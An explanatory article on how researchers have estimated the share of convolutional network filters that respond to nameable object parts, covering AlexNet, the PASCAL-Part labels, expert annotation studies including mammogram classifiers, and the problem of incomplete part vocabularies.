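# Using human judgements to estimate how many convolutional filters respond to semantic parts

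## Filters, semantic parts and the two questions one can ask about them

A convolutional neural network is a computer model that passes an image through a stack of layers, each made up of small learned detectors called filters. These networks became the dominant approach to image recognition after 2012, and researchers soon noticed that some filters seemed to respond to object parts with everyday names, such as a wheel, a leg or a face. Counting these filters requires a way to decide whether each filter in the network responds to such a part.

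Photographs on which people have outlined and named parts can be used to test what a filter responds to, but only for the parts that have been outlined, and nobody has outlined all of them. For example, a filter might respond to the door handles of cars and to little else. If the photographs have outlines for doors, wheels and windows but none for handles, the filter scores as badly as one that responds to nothing in particular. Human raters can avoid this mistake because they can look at the photographs that produce the filter's strongest responses, with the relevant regions highlighted, and type "door handle" whether or not the dataset has that label.

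### What a filter computes

A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts. At each position of the input, the network multiplies every weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. The same filter covers all positions, and the sums form a new grid, the activation map. A toy case with a 4 × 4 image (0 is dark, 1 is bright) and a 2 × 2 filter looks like this:

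$$
\text{image}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{filter}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad
\text{activation map}=\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0\\0&2&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

The 2 at the top of the middle column is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1. The filter responds where dark turns to bright from left to right, and half as strongly at the bottom, where the edge stops. Mirroring the image changes the middle column to −2, −2, −1. Most networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero, so the map for the mirrored image becomes zero everywhere.

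Each value in this map depends on only four pixels. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) defines a unit's receptive field as the set of input pixels with a path to it through the network, which here is a 2 × 2 square. If a second layer applies another 2 × 2 filter to the activation map, each of its outputs depends on four map values, which together depend on a 3 × 3 square of pixels. Receptive fields therefore grow with depth, so a filter that covers only a few values of its own input can respond to something as large as a wheel.

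To find a filter's top images, one runs a pool of images through the network, records the highest value in the filter's activation map for each image, and sorts the images by that value, highest first. In a pool of only the toy image (peak 2) and its mirror image (peak 0), the toy image would come first. The choice of pool matters because a door-handle filter has top images even in a pool of animal photographs, where none of them shows a door handle.

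### AlexNet and its fifth layer

Much of the work on part filters used one network, AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes it as five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million parameters. A variant won that year's ImageNet challenge, which involved sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The correct class was missing from the variant's top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet is now a small and old network, and counts of its part filters apply only to it.

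The table below combines filter counts and sizes from Krizhevsky and colleagues, map sizes from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), and receptive fields that Long and colleagues calculated for an input 227 pixels wide.

| Convolutional layer | Filters | Filter size (width × height × input maps) | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
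| 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 | 11 × 11 |
| 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 | 51 × 51 |
| 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 | 99 × 99 |
| 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 131 × 131 |
| 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 | 163 × 163 |

A fifth-layer filter has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights, and for every image the layer produces 256 maps of 169 values. Each value's receptive field covers about half of the image's area, far more than most parts take up.

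The region that actually drives a filter is smaller than its theoretical receptive field. Zhou and colleagues measured this region by sliding an 11 × 11 pixel patch over each top image, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recording how much the filter's response changed. In the version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the measured field after the fifth layer's pooling step averaged about 70 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 195, so it covered roughly an eighth of the area. Because the region is fairly compact, researchers can highlight it in a photograph and ask a person what is in it.

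The fifth layer became the usual one to study for several reasons. It is the last convolutional layer, so the fully connected layers use its output to choose a class. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared the filters of every layer with labelled images and found mostly colours and textures in the first two layers, with more object and part detectors in the fifth. People also agree most about this layer's filters. When Bau and colleagues asked a second group of raters to judge existing human descriptions of interpretable filters, the raters accepted 91% of them in the fifth layer and between 76% and 83% in the others. The fifth layer also has only 256 filters, few enough for people to look at every one. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), paid volunteers looked at image panels for all 256.

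Crowd workers who labelled units for Zhou and colleagues found the largest share of part units around the fourth layer of the ImageNet-trained network. Counting only in the fifth layer, as is customary, may therefore miss the layer where part units are most common.

### Semantic parts and the PASCAL-Part labels

A semantic part is a region of an object that people recognise and can name. This definition depends on human vocabulary, and training does not reward a network for matching that vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues noted that the mouth, eyes and nose are functional parts of a face that happen to have names, but that other regions could be the most useful for recognising it. A filter might respond very reliably to the strip between a dog's eyes and its nose and still not count as a part detector, because that strip has no name.

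The standard collection of part labels is PASCAL-Part, which *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced to build better animal detectors. The researchers thought a detector that fails on the whole of a curled-up cat might still find its head, so they needed photographs with the heads, torsos and legs marked. They drew a mask, a pixel-by-pixel outline, for each body part. They chose the list of parts to suit animal detection, not to probe the inside of neural networks.

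The dataset's own web page, *pascal parts*, gives the full list for 20 object classes, with masks on 10,103 training and validation photographs. A person has 24 labelled parts, down to the left and right eyebrow. A car has 13:

- doors, wheels, windows, headlights
- left and right mirrors
- front and back licence plates
- front, back, left, right and roof sides

The parts list does not include a door handle. For bicycles, it includes the saddle, handlebar, chain wheel, headlight and two wheels, but not the pedals. For televisions, it includes only the screen. It has no parts for chairs, dining tables, sofas or boats. The page shows only a silhouette for boats, which have no consistent set of parts.

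Bau and colleagues merged PASCAL-Part with four other collections into a larger dataset, Broden, which has 234 part classes. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values over the whole dataset. They then compared these regions with the regions given each label, using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They counted a unit as a detector of a concept if its IoU with that concept's label exceeded 0.04.

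The door-handle filter fails such a test on any dataset that labels doors but not handles. Suppose the handle takes up 2% of the door. Even if the filter highlights exactly the handles, the intersection with "door" is the handle and the union is the whole door, so the IoU is 0.02. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will not score well. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats the warning. A larger vocabulary reduces the problem, but only a complete one would remove it.

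### Part coverage and filter coverage

One can ask what share of parts have at least one filter, or combination of filters, that responds to them. This is called part coverage. One can also ask how many filters respond to any part. This is measured by filter coverage, the share of filters to which raters assign a concept, counted here for parts only. The two measures are easy to confuse because both seem to describe how well a network represents parts, but they can differ widely. In the fifth layer of one AlexNet, researchers found detectors for 34 of 105 labelled parts, while human raters matched only 7% of the filters to a part in the average object class.

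In an invented example, a layer has ten filters and the dataset labels four car parts: wheel, window, mirror and headlight. Three filters respond to wheels, one to door handles, one to petrol caps, and the other five to nothing anyone can name.

| | Using the four labels | Using every part a person can name here |
|---|---|---|
| Part coverage | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Filter coverage | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |

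If two of the five unnameable filters responded to wheels instead, filter coverage would rise by 20 percentage points in both columns, but part coverage would not change.

Missing labels do different things to the two measures. Part coverage is always relative to a list, and a longer list can move it either way: adding handles and petrol caps raised it here, but adding spark plugs and seat belts, to which no filter responds, would have lowered it. For filter coverage the error has a fixed direction. Write $L$ for the labelled parts and $N$ for all the parts people can name, so that $L$ is a subset of $N$. Then

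$$
\{\text{filters that respond to some part in } L\}\ \subseteq\ \{\text{filters that respond to some part in } N\}.
$$

Every filter that matches a labelled part also matches a nameable one, but some filters may match only nameable parts that have no label. The share estimated from $L$ therefore cannot exceed the true share, and it falls short by exactly the share of filters that match only unlabelled parts. In the invented case, two of the ten filters are of this kind.

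The argument assumes that filters are matched to parts without errors. A very loose overlap threshold would count the door-handle filter as a door detector, and would also count filters that respond to no part. An incomplete dataset could therefore overstate how many filters respond to parts, but only if the matching is inaccurate. Human raters are the most direct way to cover the parts missing from the dataset, because they can label any part they have a word for.

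### What people believed before anyone counted

The belief that filters detect parts came from inspecting the images that activate them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network close to AlexNet and, for a random subset of filters, displayed the patches of ImageNet validation images that produced the nine strongest activations. Next to each patch they showed a reconstruction of the pattern that had caused the response, made by running the network's operations in reverse. They pointed out dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth layer, and entire objects such as keyboards and dogs in the fifth. Some filters needed careful interpretation. For example, the nine patches for one fifth-layer filter had little in common in the foreground, and only the reconstructions showed that the filter responded to the grass in the background.

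Zeiler and Fergus also masked the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs facing the camera, and checked whether the fifth layer's values rose and fell in the same pattern from one dog to the next. On their measure, where lower means more consistent, masking an eye gave 0.067 or 0.069 and masking the nose 0.079, against 0.107 for random regions. This is decent evidence that the layer responds to eyes similarly across dogs, though five dogs are very few. The test covered all the layer's filters together, as did a larger study by Long and colleagues. Their simple classifier used all 256 fifth-layer values near a marked point, such as a cat's left eye, and named the point correctly 54% of the time on average, against 20% with the first layer. A layer can carry that information even if none of its filters is devoted to eyes.

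Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, came closer to studying single filters. They treated individual units as object detectors, ran each over about 10 million image regions and displayed the regions with the highest scores. Of the six units they showed, some responded to people or text, and others to dot patterns or shiny reflections. Six units are enough to show that such detectors exist, but not to estimate what percentage of all units they make up.

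*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) makes no claim about individual filters and parts, although later work on part filters also cites it as an early observation of such filters. Simonyan and colleagues generated images that raise the network's score for a whole class, and computed maps of the pixels to which that score is most sensitive. A viewer may well recognise parts in these pictures, but they reflect the class score, to which every filter can contribute, rather than the response of any single filter.

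Zeiler and Fergus did not report what share of filters respond to semantic parts either, and they relied on their own interpretation of their visualisations. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, called this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation methods in general, since the person judging the results is typically the one who invented the method. Looking at only the top nine activations is also a problem, because a filter that responds to birds' legs in those nine may respond to many other things in the next thousand, which the viewer does not see.

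## Experts who labelled every filter

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, replaced this kind of casual inspection with a fixed question about every filter in the fifth layer of one AlexNet. They used the same number of images and the same pass mark for each filter, and let the people who answered type any name they liked. The 7% quoted earlier is their result.

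Their network started as an ordinary AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Girshick and colleagues had then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to detect the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC, the dataset that supplies PASCAL-Part's photographs. The questions covered only the 16 classes that have labelled parts.

### One question for each filter and class

The paper prints the panel for filter 186 and cars as an example. To make a panel like this and get an answer, the procedure went as follows:

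1. The researchers ran the cars in the dataset through the network and kept the ten on which the filter's highest activation was largest.
2. They darkened the ten photographs and lifted the shading where the filter responded, in proportion to the activation. They put a green square on the maximum.
3. An annotator decided whether the highlighted areas systematically covered the same concept. "Systematically" meant in at least seven of the ten photographs.
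4. The annotator chose one of five answers: yes, a semantic part; yes, background; yes, something else; no; or not sure. After a "yes", the annotator also typed the name of the concept.

The seven-of-ten rule separates filters that respond to one part from filters that highlight parts only occasionally. If a filter highlights a wheel in four photographs, a window in three and the road in three, the answer is "no", even though every highlighted area has a name, because none of them is highlighted in seven photographs.

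With 256 filters and 16 classes, there were 4,096 questions. Two expert annotators took eight classes each, plus one of the other's so that the researchers could compare their answers. They agreed on 79% of the shared questions. Each annotator answered 2,304 questions, which would mean about 19 hours of looking at shaded photographs, assuming half a minute per question. That is feasible for a layer of this size but not for a much larger one.

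### What the annotators recognised

The shares below are averages over the 16 classes. The share for "not sure" and all filter counts except the one in the first row are calculated from the percentages.

| Answer | Share of filters | Filters out of 256 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic part | 7% | 18 | face (cat), arm (person), wheel (bicycle) |
| Background | 3% | about 8 | grass (cow), road (motorbike) |
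| Something else | 10% | about 26 | white (person), legs and beak (bird), top with sky (train) |
| No | 78% | about 200 | one filter on cars, another on potted plants |
| Not sure | about 2% | about 5 | |

For a typical class, nearly four in five filters had no concept that an annotator could identify in at least seven of the ten photographs. Earlier picture galleries had given the impression that far more filters responded to identifiable concepts.

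The "something else" row is larger than the row for parts. Colours and textures were the most common answers there, but the row also includes pieces of parts, assemblies of several parts, and regions that straddle a part and the background. In dogs, one filter responded to the area between the eyes and the nose, which has no name. The filter for a bird's legs and beak responded to two named parts, but to neither consistently enough. A looser definition of "part" would move some of these filters to the first row, but the paper does not report how many.

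Several of the 18 part filters often respond to the same part. The annotators named between five and six different parts per class on average, so there were about three filters per part.

### A filter for wheels, legs and paws

The annotators judged every filter once for each class, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could check whether a filter responded to the same thing in different classes. Background filters mostly did. A filter that responded to grass behind cows also responded to grass behind most other classes photographed outdoors. Colour filters were similarly consistent, and so were some part filters, including a few that responded to wheels, or to legs, on several kinds of object.

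Other part filters responded to different parts depending on the object. One responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. Researchers now call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

Whether anyone notices that a filter responds to different parts in different classes depends on how they choose its top images. Suppose they took the ten strongest responses across all classes. If these were four wheels, three legs and three paws, no part would reach the required seven and the filter would get a "no". If cars produced higher activations than the animals did, all ten photographs would show wheels, and the filter would be recorded as a wheel detector. Asking about each class separately avoids both outcomes, but the filter then counts as a part filter three times, under three names, and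 an annotator looking at the panel for cars cannot see that it also responds to cows' legs. A "yes" in this experiment therefore means only that the filter's strongest responses *within one class* fall on one part, so a response in a photograph of unknown content does not necessarily indicate a wheel.

This may be less of a problem for the network than for the person labelling the filter. Later layers receive all 256 activation maps, so they can combine this filter's response with other filters' responses to car windows in one photograph and to fur in another. But the label "wheel" is then correct only in combination with the activity of those other filters.

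Alternatively, the filter may respond to a single thing that wheels, legs and paws share. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest this and describe it as a higher-order stimulus that people are not aware of. An obvious candidate is the place where an object meets the ground, since all three parts are found there and a fifth-layer filter receives input from much of the surrounding area. The paper does not test any candidate, but showing the filter a wheel leaning against a wall, or a cat on its back with its paws in the air, could test this one.

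Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), includes the same experiment and adds that 131 of the 256 filters respond to a semantic part in at least one class. With 18 part filters in each of 16 classes, the annotators gave roughly 290 "semantic part" answers, a little over two on average for each of these 131 filters. Gonzalez-Garcia takes this to confirm that classes share part filters. They clearly do, but the count does not distinguish a filter for the wheels of cars and bicycles from the filter for wheels, legs and paws. The names that the annotators typed could be used to separate these two cases, but neither the paper nor the thesis includes a count of them.

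### Conditions that favoured parts, and some that did not

Alongside the rating experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared the same filters with the PASCAL-Part labels, and they deliberately made this test easy. They cropped every photograph to the hand-drawn box around the object, plus a little background, and warped the crop to a fixed size. This gives car wheels a similar size and position from one car to the next, which suits a fixed-size filter. They also used photographs from the network's own training set, on which a filter may well behave more regularly than on new ones.

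The annotators' panels also drew on individual objects of a known class, so these conditions probably helped the filters there too. If so, the 7% is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate for unfamiliar, uncropped photographs. The crops may also partly explain the low figure for background filters, since a filter for sky has little to respond to when the researchers have cut away most of the sky.

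The choice of network could matter as well, because a network trained to find objects might have more use for parts than one trained to do something else. The test with labelled parts gives some idea of how much. Its measure is average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector finds most instances of a part with few false alarms. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues averaged it over 105 parts, using the best combination of fifth-layer filters for each part:

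| Network | Trained for | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as used with the annotators | ImageNet classes, then object detection | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet classes only | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Recognising scenes, such as beaches | 18.1 |
| VGG16, a deeper network | ImageNet classes, then object detection | 26.1 |

Fine-tuning for detection made only a one-point difference, so the annotators would probably have found a similar share of part filters in an ordinary ImageNet AlexNet. They would probably have found fewer in the network for scenes. These are guesses based on a different measure, since the annotators looked at only the network fine-tuned for detection.

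Some features of the protocol could instead make it miss part filters. The highlighting is coarse because, according to the thesis, each pixel's shading is interpolated from the closest of the map's 13 × 13 values. A small part such as an ear therefore appears as a soft patch of light that also covers its surroundings. The peak of the response can also lie to one side of the part that causes it. In the test with labelled parts, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues corrected for this by training a small model for each pair of filter and part to shift and resize the highlighted region. The best single filter for each part averaged 19.0 with the correction and 6.1 without it. The annotators saw uncorrected highlighting, so if a filter responded reliably to the roofs of trains but peaked slightly above them, an annotator would see a region half full of sky and might well choose "something else".

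The annotators also judged filters one at a time, so their answers would miss any part that the network represents through several filters together, none of which is reliable alone. Combining filters raised the average from 19.0 to the 24.2 in the table, so the network does represent parts this way to some extent.

The effect of the choice of annotators on the result is less clear. The paper calls them experts, but neither it nor the thesis identifies them or their field of expertise. Recognising a horse's hoof takes no training, so their expertise was presumably in reading activation maps. People with that skill who are willing to answer 2,304 questions are easiest to find in one's own research group. Someone who knows what a study is about may lean towards one answer in doubtful cases. With 256 filters, switching the answer for five of them in every class would move the share of part filters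 by about two percentage points, which is a lot when the share is 7%.

Letting annotators name parts freely allowed the experiment to go beyond the dataset's labels, and it also let them choose the level of detail. For several animals, they typed "belly" and "back" where the dataset has only "torso". A free name cannot be wrong in the way a choice from a list can, and someone has to decide afterwards which names mean the same thing.

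### Radiologists and mammogram classifiers

Almost anyone could do the annotators' job with everyday photographs. In medical images, a person without training sees pale smudges and white specks, and would probably label most units "texture". For *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018) therefore asked two breast-imaging radiologists and one medical physicist, all of whom co-wrote the paper, to name what units respond to.

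The researchers started with four networks trained on ImageNet, one of them an AlexNet, and fine-tuned them on patches cut from a public collection of 2,500 mammography studies. The only label on a patch was whether it contained cancer. Given one cancerous patch and one other patch, the four networks scored the cancerous one higher between 86% and 89% of the time. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, the researchers then collected the patches with the highest activations and highlighted the region that caused the activation, much as in the AlexNet experiment.

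The experts had more evidence than ten shaded pictures. They first formed a guess from a preview of each unit, and could then open a page with more patches and the whole mammogram around each one. On a form, they recorded whether the images showed any recognisable phenomenon, what it was, and how it related to breast cancer. There was no pass mark such as seven out of ten.

Wu and colleagues compared the descriptions of 134 units with the BI-RADS lexicon, the standard vocabulary in which radiologists report what they find in breast images. Many of the descriptions matched it:

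- masses with a spiculated edge, meaning that spikes radiate from them
- calcifications, which are small deposits of calcium
- architectural distortion, where the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern
- fatty breast texture

The networks had learned to separate these things although none of them appeared in the training labels. One unit responded to the pectoralis muscle of the chest, which has no category in the lexicon.

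Some of the less clear units had no apparent connection with cancer and looked spurious, while others responded to a mixture, such as masses together with calcifications. The experts could see these mixtures directly because each unit's patches came from the whole collection. The AlexNet annotators saw only one class at a time, so they could not have spotted the filter for wheels, legs and paws from a single panel.

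The study does not report what fraction of units the experts could name, and such a fraction would be hard to use because of how the units were selected. Each survey contained 40 to 50 units from one network. The researchers chose some because their top patches mostly contained cancer, and the rest at random. The surveys are good evidence that units for recognisable medical findings exist in all four networks, but they cannot be used to estimate how common those units are.

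A follow-up by largely the same team, *DeepMiner* (2018), does give a count. Wu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the network ResNet-152 to classify patches as normal, benign or malignant. They judged it infeasible to have experts annotate all 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer. Each AlexNet annotator answered slightly more questions than that, so the obstacle was presumably specialists' time and the length of each answer more than the number of units.

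They kept the units that contributed most to the network's decisions. For a unit $u$, an image $x$ and an output class $c$, they defined

$$
\text{influence}_{u,c}(x) = \Big(\max_{\text{positions}} a_u(x)\Big)\times w_{u,c},
$$

where $a_u(x)$ is the unit's activation map and $w_{u,c}$ is the weight that connects the unit to the class in the final layer. A unit that peaks at 5 and has a weight of 0.2 for "malignant" has an influence of 1 on that answer. For each class, they took the 20 units that were most often among the influential ones. For the malignant class, these 20 filled 76% of the places among the eight most influential units per image, compared with 70% for benign and 59% for normal. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at all 60 units, and at least one of them could name a medical phenomenon for 45.

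That is 75%, against 7% in AlexNet, but most of the gap comes from how the two studies counted. In *DeepMiner*, Wu and colleagues looked only at influential units. Among the AlexNet filters that mattered most for a class, annotators also recognised something in about 74%. *DeepMiner* counted a unit if either expert named any medical phenomenon, including textures and edges that the AlexNet annotators would have filed under "something else". The 45 named units are 2% of the 2,048 in the whole layer, but this is only a lower limit because nobody looked at the other 1,988.

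The experts' labels show more clearly what domain knowledge adds. The experts described one unit as responding to malignant pleomorphic calcifications (deposits that vary in shape) and another as responding to benign calcifications in blood vessels. A layperson would see only that both units respond to white marks, but a radiologist knows that the first kind is a warning sign and the second is harmless, which is the distinction the network has to learn. In one case, the network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant. The experts had labelled the unit that most influenced this decision as detecting calcified vessels, so a doctor who read the label would have had a reason to doubt the result.

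To test the names on new images, the researchers compared them with the reports that radiologists had originally written, using a measure of how similar the words in two texts are in meaning. The name of the most influential unit scored 0.627 on average, and the names of the top eight scored 0.533. The higher score for the most influential unit is encouraging, but the paper does not give a score for names drawn at random from the annotated units. Words such as "mass" and "calcification" appear in many mammogram reports, so even random names might score fairly well.

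Experts are also more likely than other people to see a finding in an ambiguous patch, because their job is to look for findings, and the form included a question about cancer for every phenomenon they described. A few panels of randomly chosen patches, mixed in with the real panels, would have shown how often the experts named a pattern that wasn't there.

Newer work on medical images has mostly moved away from having experts name units one by one. It often uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a layer's activity with a few active features out of a large set. *Mammo-FM* (2025), which describes a large mammogram model, turns 2,048 values at each image position into 16,384 such features. One person spending half a minute on each feature would need almost 140 hours to look at them all. The researchers instead estimated which features contribute most to the predicted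 cancer risk, and described those using the model's own link between images and text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) also automates the naming. It selects the 100 features that score highest on a measure of responding to only one concept, then takes the top 20 images for each and keeps the five that differ most from one another. The AlexNet panels lacked this safeguard, and ten nearly identical photographs of the same kind of car can make a filter look more consistent than it is.

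In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) went back to outlines, comparing a mammogram model's features with regions that people had marked as masses or suspicious calcifications. The most active features often aligned with these regions. Nakka also found several confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. With outlines, no expert is needed during the test, but features can again be matched only to a fixed list of concepts.

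## Parts missing from annotated datasets

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested their 256 filters against a fixed list of outlined parts, so the results can be compared with what the annotators found. They made the list from PASCAL-Part by merging labels, such as those for a car's front-left and back-left wheels. They also dropped tiny parts, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten examples or fewer, such as bicycle headlights. That left 105 parts in 16 object classes.

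### Turning filters into part detectors

An activation map shows where a filter responds, but it does not draw a box around a wheel. The researchers therefore converted each filter into a detector:

1. They treated every local peak in the activation map as a detection, however weak, and used the height of the peak as its score.
2. They took the peak's receptive field and used a small linear model to shift and resize it to fit the part.
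3. They removed duplicate boxes, and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the box around a labelled part was at least 0.4. A box of exactly the right size can be off by about 43% of its width and still pass.

The linear model uses 11 numbers, written $\gamma$: the coordinates $(c_x, c_y)$ of the receptive field's centre, and the nine activation values at and around the peak. For each pair of filter and part, it learns four sets of weights $u$ and predicts the box's centre, width and height:

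$$
x = c_x + u_x\cdot\gamma,\qquad y = c_y + u_y\cdot\gamma,\qquad \text{width} = u_w\cdot\gamma,\qquad \text{height} = u_h\cdot\gamma
$$

The researchers reasoned that a filter should count as a detector of a part if it fires at a constant position relative to that part. For example, if a filter always peaks at the bottom edge of a wheel, the model learns to move the box up.

They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the part's instances that it finds. To compute average precision, one ranks the boxes by score, goes down the list, and notes the precision each time a new instance turns up. One then averages these values over all instances, with a zero for each instance that the detector misses. Suppose the photographs contain four wheels, and a detector draws five boxes,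 of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Then

$$
\text{average precision} = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{2}+\frac{3}{4}+0\right) \approx 0.69,
$$

or 69 out of 100. The same five boxes would score lower if the wrong ones were at the top.

One filter may respond only to wheels seen from the side and another only to wheels seen at an angle, so the researchers also looked for combinations of filters. There are far too many combinations of 256 filters to try them all, so they searched with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly mixes and alters the better ones. Each of the 200 candidates specified which of the 256 filters to include, and the search ran for 100 rounds. A candidate's fitness was the average precision of all its filters' boxes pooled together, so including a filter raised fitness if it found instances that the others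 missed and lowered it if it mostly added false alarms.

On average, the search chose about 19 filters per part, and its combinations scored 24.2. Taking the same number of individually best filters gave 18.8, slightly worse than the single best filter, and using all 256 gave 9.2. For car wheels, ten runs of the search from different starting points gave almost identical scores. However, the researchers appear to have chosen and scored the combinations on the same photographs, which would inflate the combinations' scores.

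### 34 parts or 71

A part passed if its best combination of fifth-layer filters scored above 30. By this standard, the layer detected 34 of the 105 parts. Under the researchers' looser standard, 71 parts passed because the combination found more than half of their instances, regardless of false alarms.

For at least 37 parts, some combination of filters finds most of the instances but also responds often to other things. For example, a combination might draw 600 boxes on photographs containing 100 mirrors and correctly find 60 of them. Its recall is 60%, but nine boxes in ten are wrong, so its response is poor evidence that a mirror is present. Whether the network counts as having a mirror detector depends on whether one judges it by the mirrors it finds or by the boxes it gets wrong.

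The count of 71 is probably too high. Every peak counts as a detection, so a combination of 19 filters can easily put dozens of boxes on one object, and some will land on the right part by chance. The paper gives no recall figures for randomly chosen filters, which would show how often this happens.

The count of 34 has a similar problem with large parts, which is clear from the first layer's scores. The filters in that layer cover only 11 × 11 pixels and respond to simple edges and colours.

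| Part | Best first-layer filter | Best fifth-layer filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 |

An edge filter scores well above the pass mark of 30 on cow torsos, although it cannot recognise a torso in any useful sense. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues note that first-layer filters score zero on the torsos without the box adjustment. In a crop around a cow, the torso is large and usually in about the same place, so the adjusted box presumably lands on it almost wherever the filter fires. The adjustment is not enough for heads, so the high scores in the fifth layer must come from the filters themselves. Across all 105 parts, average precision rises with the part's relative size (a correlation of 0.7). This may partly reflect what the network learned and partly how easy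 large parts are to hit.

### What the annotators found

The two annotators matched filters to 59 of the labelled parts, many more than the 34 that passed the detection test. The two sets overlap only partly:

| | Annotators matched a filter to the part | Annotators did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision above 30 | 24 parts | 10 parts |
| Average precision of 30 or below | 35 parts | 36 parts |

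The difference in method explains the 35 parts that only the annotators found. The annotators judged only a filter's ten strongest responses within a class, whereas the detection test used every instance in the dataset, penalised false alarms and required a fairly accurate box. If a filter highlights paws in the ten cat photographs where it responds most strongly and various other things in the next hundred, the annotator labels it "paw" but its average precision is low.

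The ten parts that only the detection test found are more surprising, because the annotators' test was easier. Four are animal torsos, for which the annotators typed "belly" or "back". Four are sides of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, which are viewpoints more than parts. The other two are the stern of an aeroplane and the body of a bottle. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that nearly all the real parts among the 34 also passed the human test.

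That conclusion is reasonable, but two things weaken it. The annotators found 56% of all labelled parts, so they would have matched about 19 of 34 parts chosen at random, and 24 is not far above that. The torsos and the bottle body are also large regions, for which even an edge filter can pass the detection test. The annotators may have disagreed with the test on these parts because the filters do not respond to the whole torso, and not only because people prefer narrower names. The paper's results table also gives 24.4 for the stern's best combination, which is below the pass mark, so either the table or the list of ten contains an error.

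The annotators also named parts that have no label in the dataset. The text of the paper puts their number at 29, but the published table lists 28, as does the table in Gonzalez-Garcia's thesis:

| Object | Unlabelled parts that the annotators named |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | frame, hub, spokes, tire, tube |
| Bottle | base, finish, neck, shoulder |
| Horse | belly, forehead, shoulder |
| Train | engine, headlight, window |
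| Car | fender, grill |
| Potted plant | pot rim, soil |
| Bird, cow, sheep | belly (each) |
| Aeroplane, bus, cat | nose, hood, back |
| Dog, motorbike, person | forehead, rim, crotch |

Adding these 29 parts to the 59 labelled ones gives 88, so the best part dataset of the time lacked labels for 33% of the parts the annotators recognised, or 32% if the count is 28 rather than 29. The table does not include the door handle, which the paper uses as its example of an unlabelled part.

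At least 15 of the 28 entries are pieces of a larger part that has a label. All four bottle parts belong to the bottle body, the bellies and the cat's back belong to torsos, and the spokes belong to a wheel. The dataset's labels were too coarse for these entries, and it had no suitable label at all for others, such as the car's fender or the soil in a plant pot. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the network's filters tend to respond to more localised parts rather than a whole torso, and that they respond to parts such as the fender (a semicircle) and the grill (a grid) because of their distinctive shapes. They do not test the explanation about shapes.

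A third of the named parts are missing from the dataset, but the share of part filters that respond only to those parts need not be a third. The paper does not report how many of the roughly 18 part filters per class do so, and a count that used only the dataset's labels would miss them. If part filters were spread evenly over the named parts, that count would give a little under 5% instead of 7%.

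The annotators' names also cannot give part coverage for the wider list. An annotator writes down an unlabelled part only when a filter responds to it, so parts without a responding filter, such as spark plugs and seat belts, are missing from the total. Adding the 29 parts to both the number of parts covered and the total would therefore give a percentage that is too high (88 of 134, or 66%).

### Why a list of parts has no natural end

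A bicycle wheel has a hub, spokes, a rim and a tyre, and the tyre has a tread and a valve. Nothing about a bicycle determines where such a list should stop. One can also group parts into assemblies, such as the legs and beak to which one bird filter responded. English has no word for some regions, such as the area between a dog's eyes and nose, though it happens to have one for the neighbouring "forehead", which the annotators accepted as a part.

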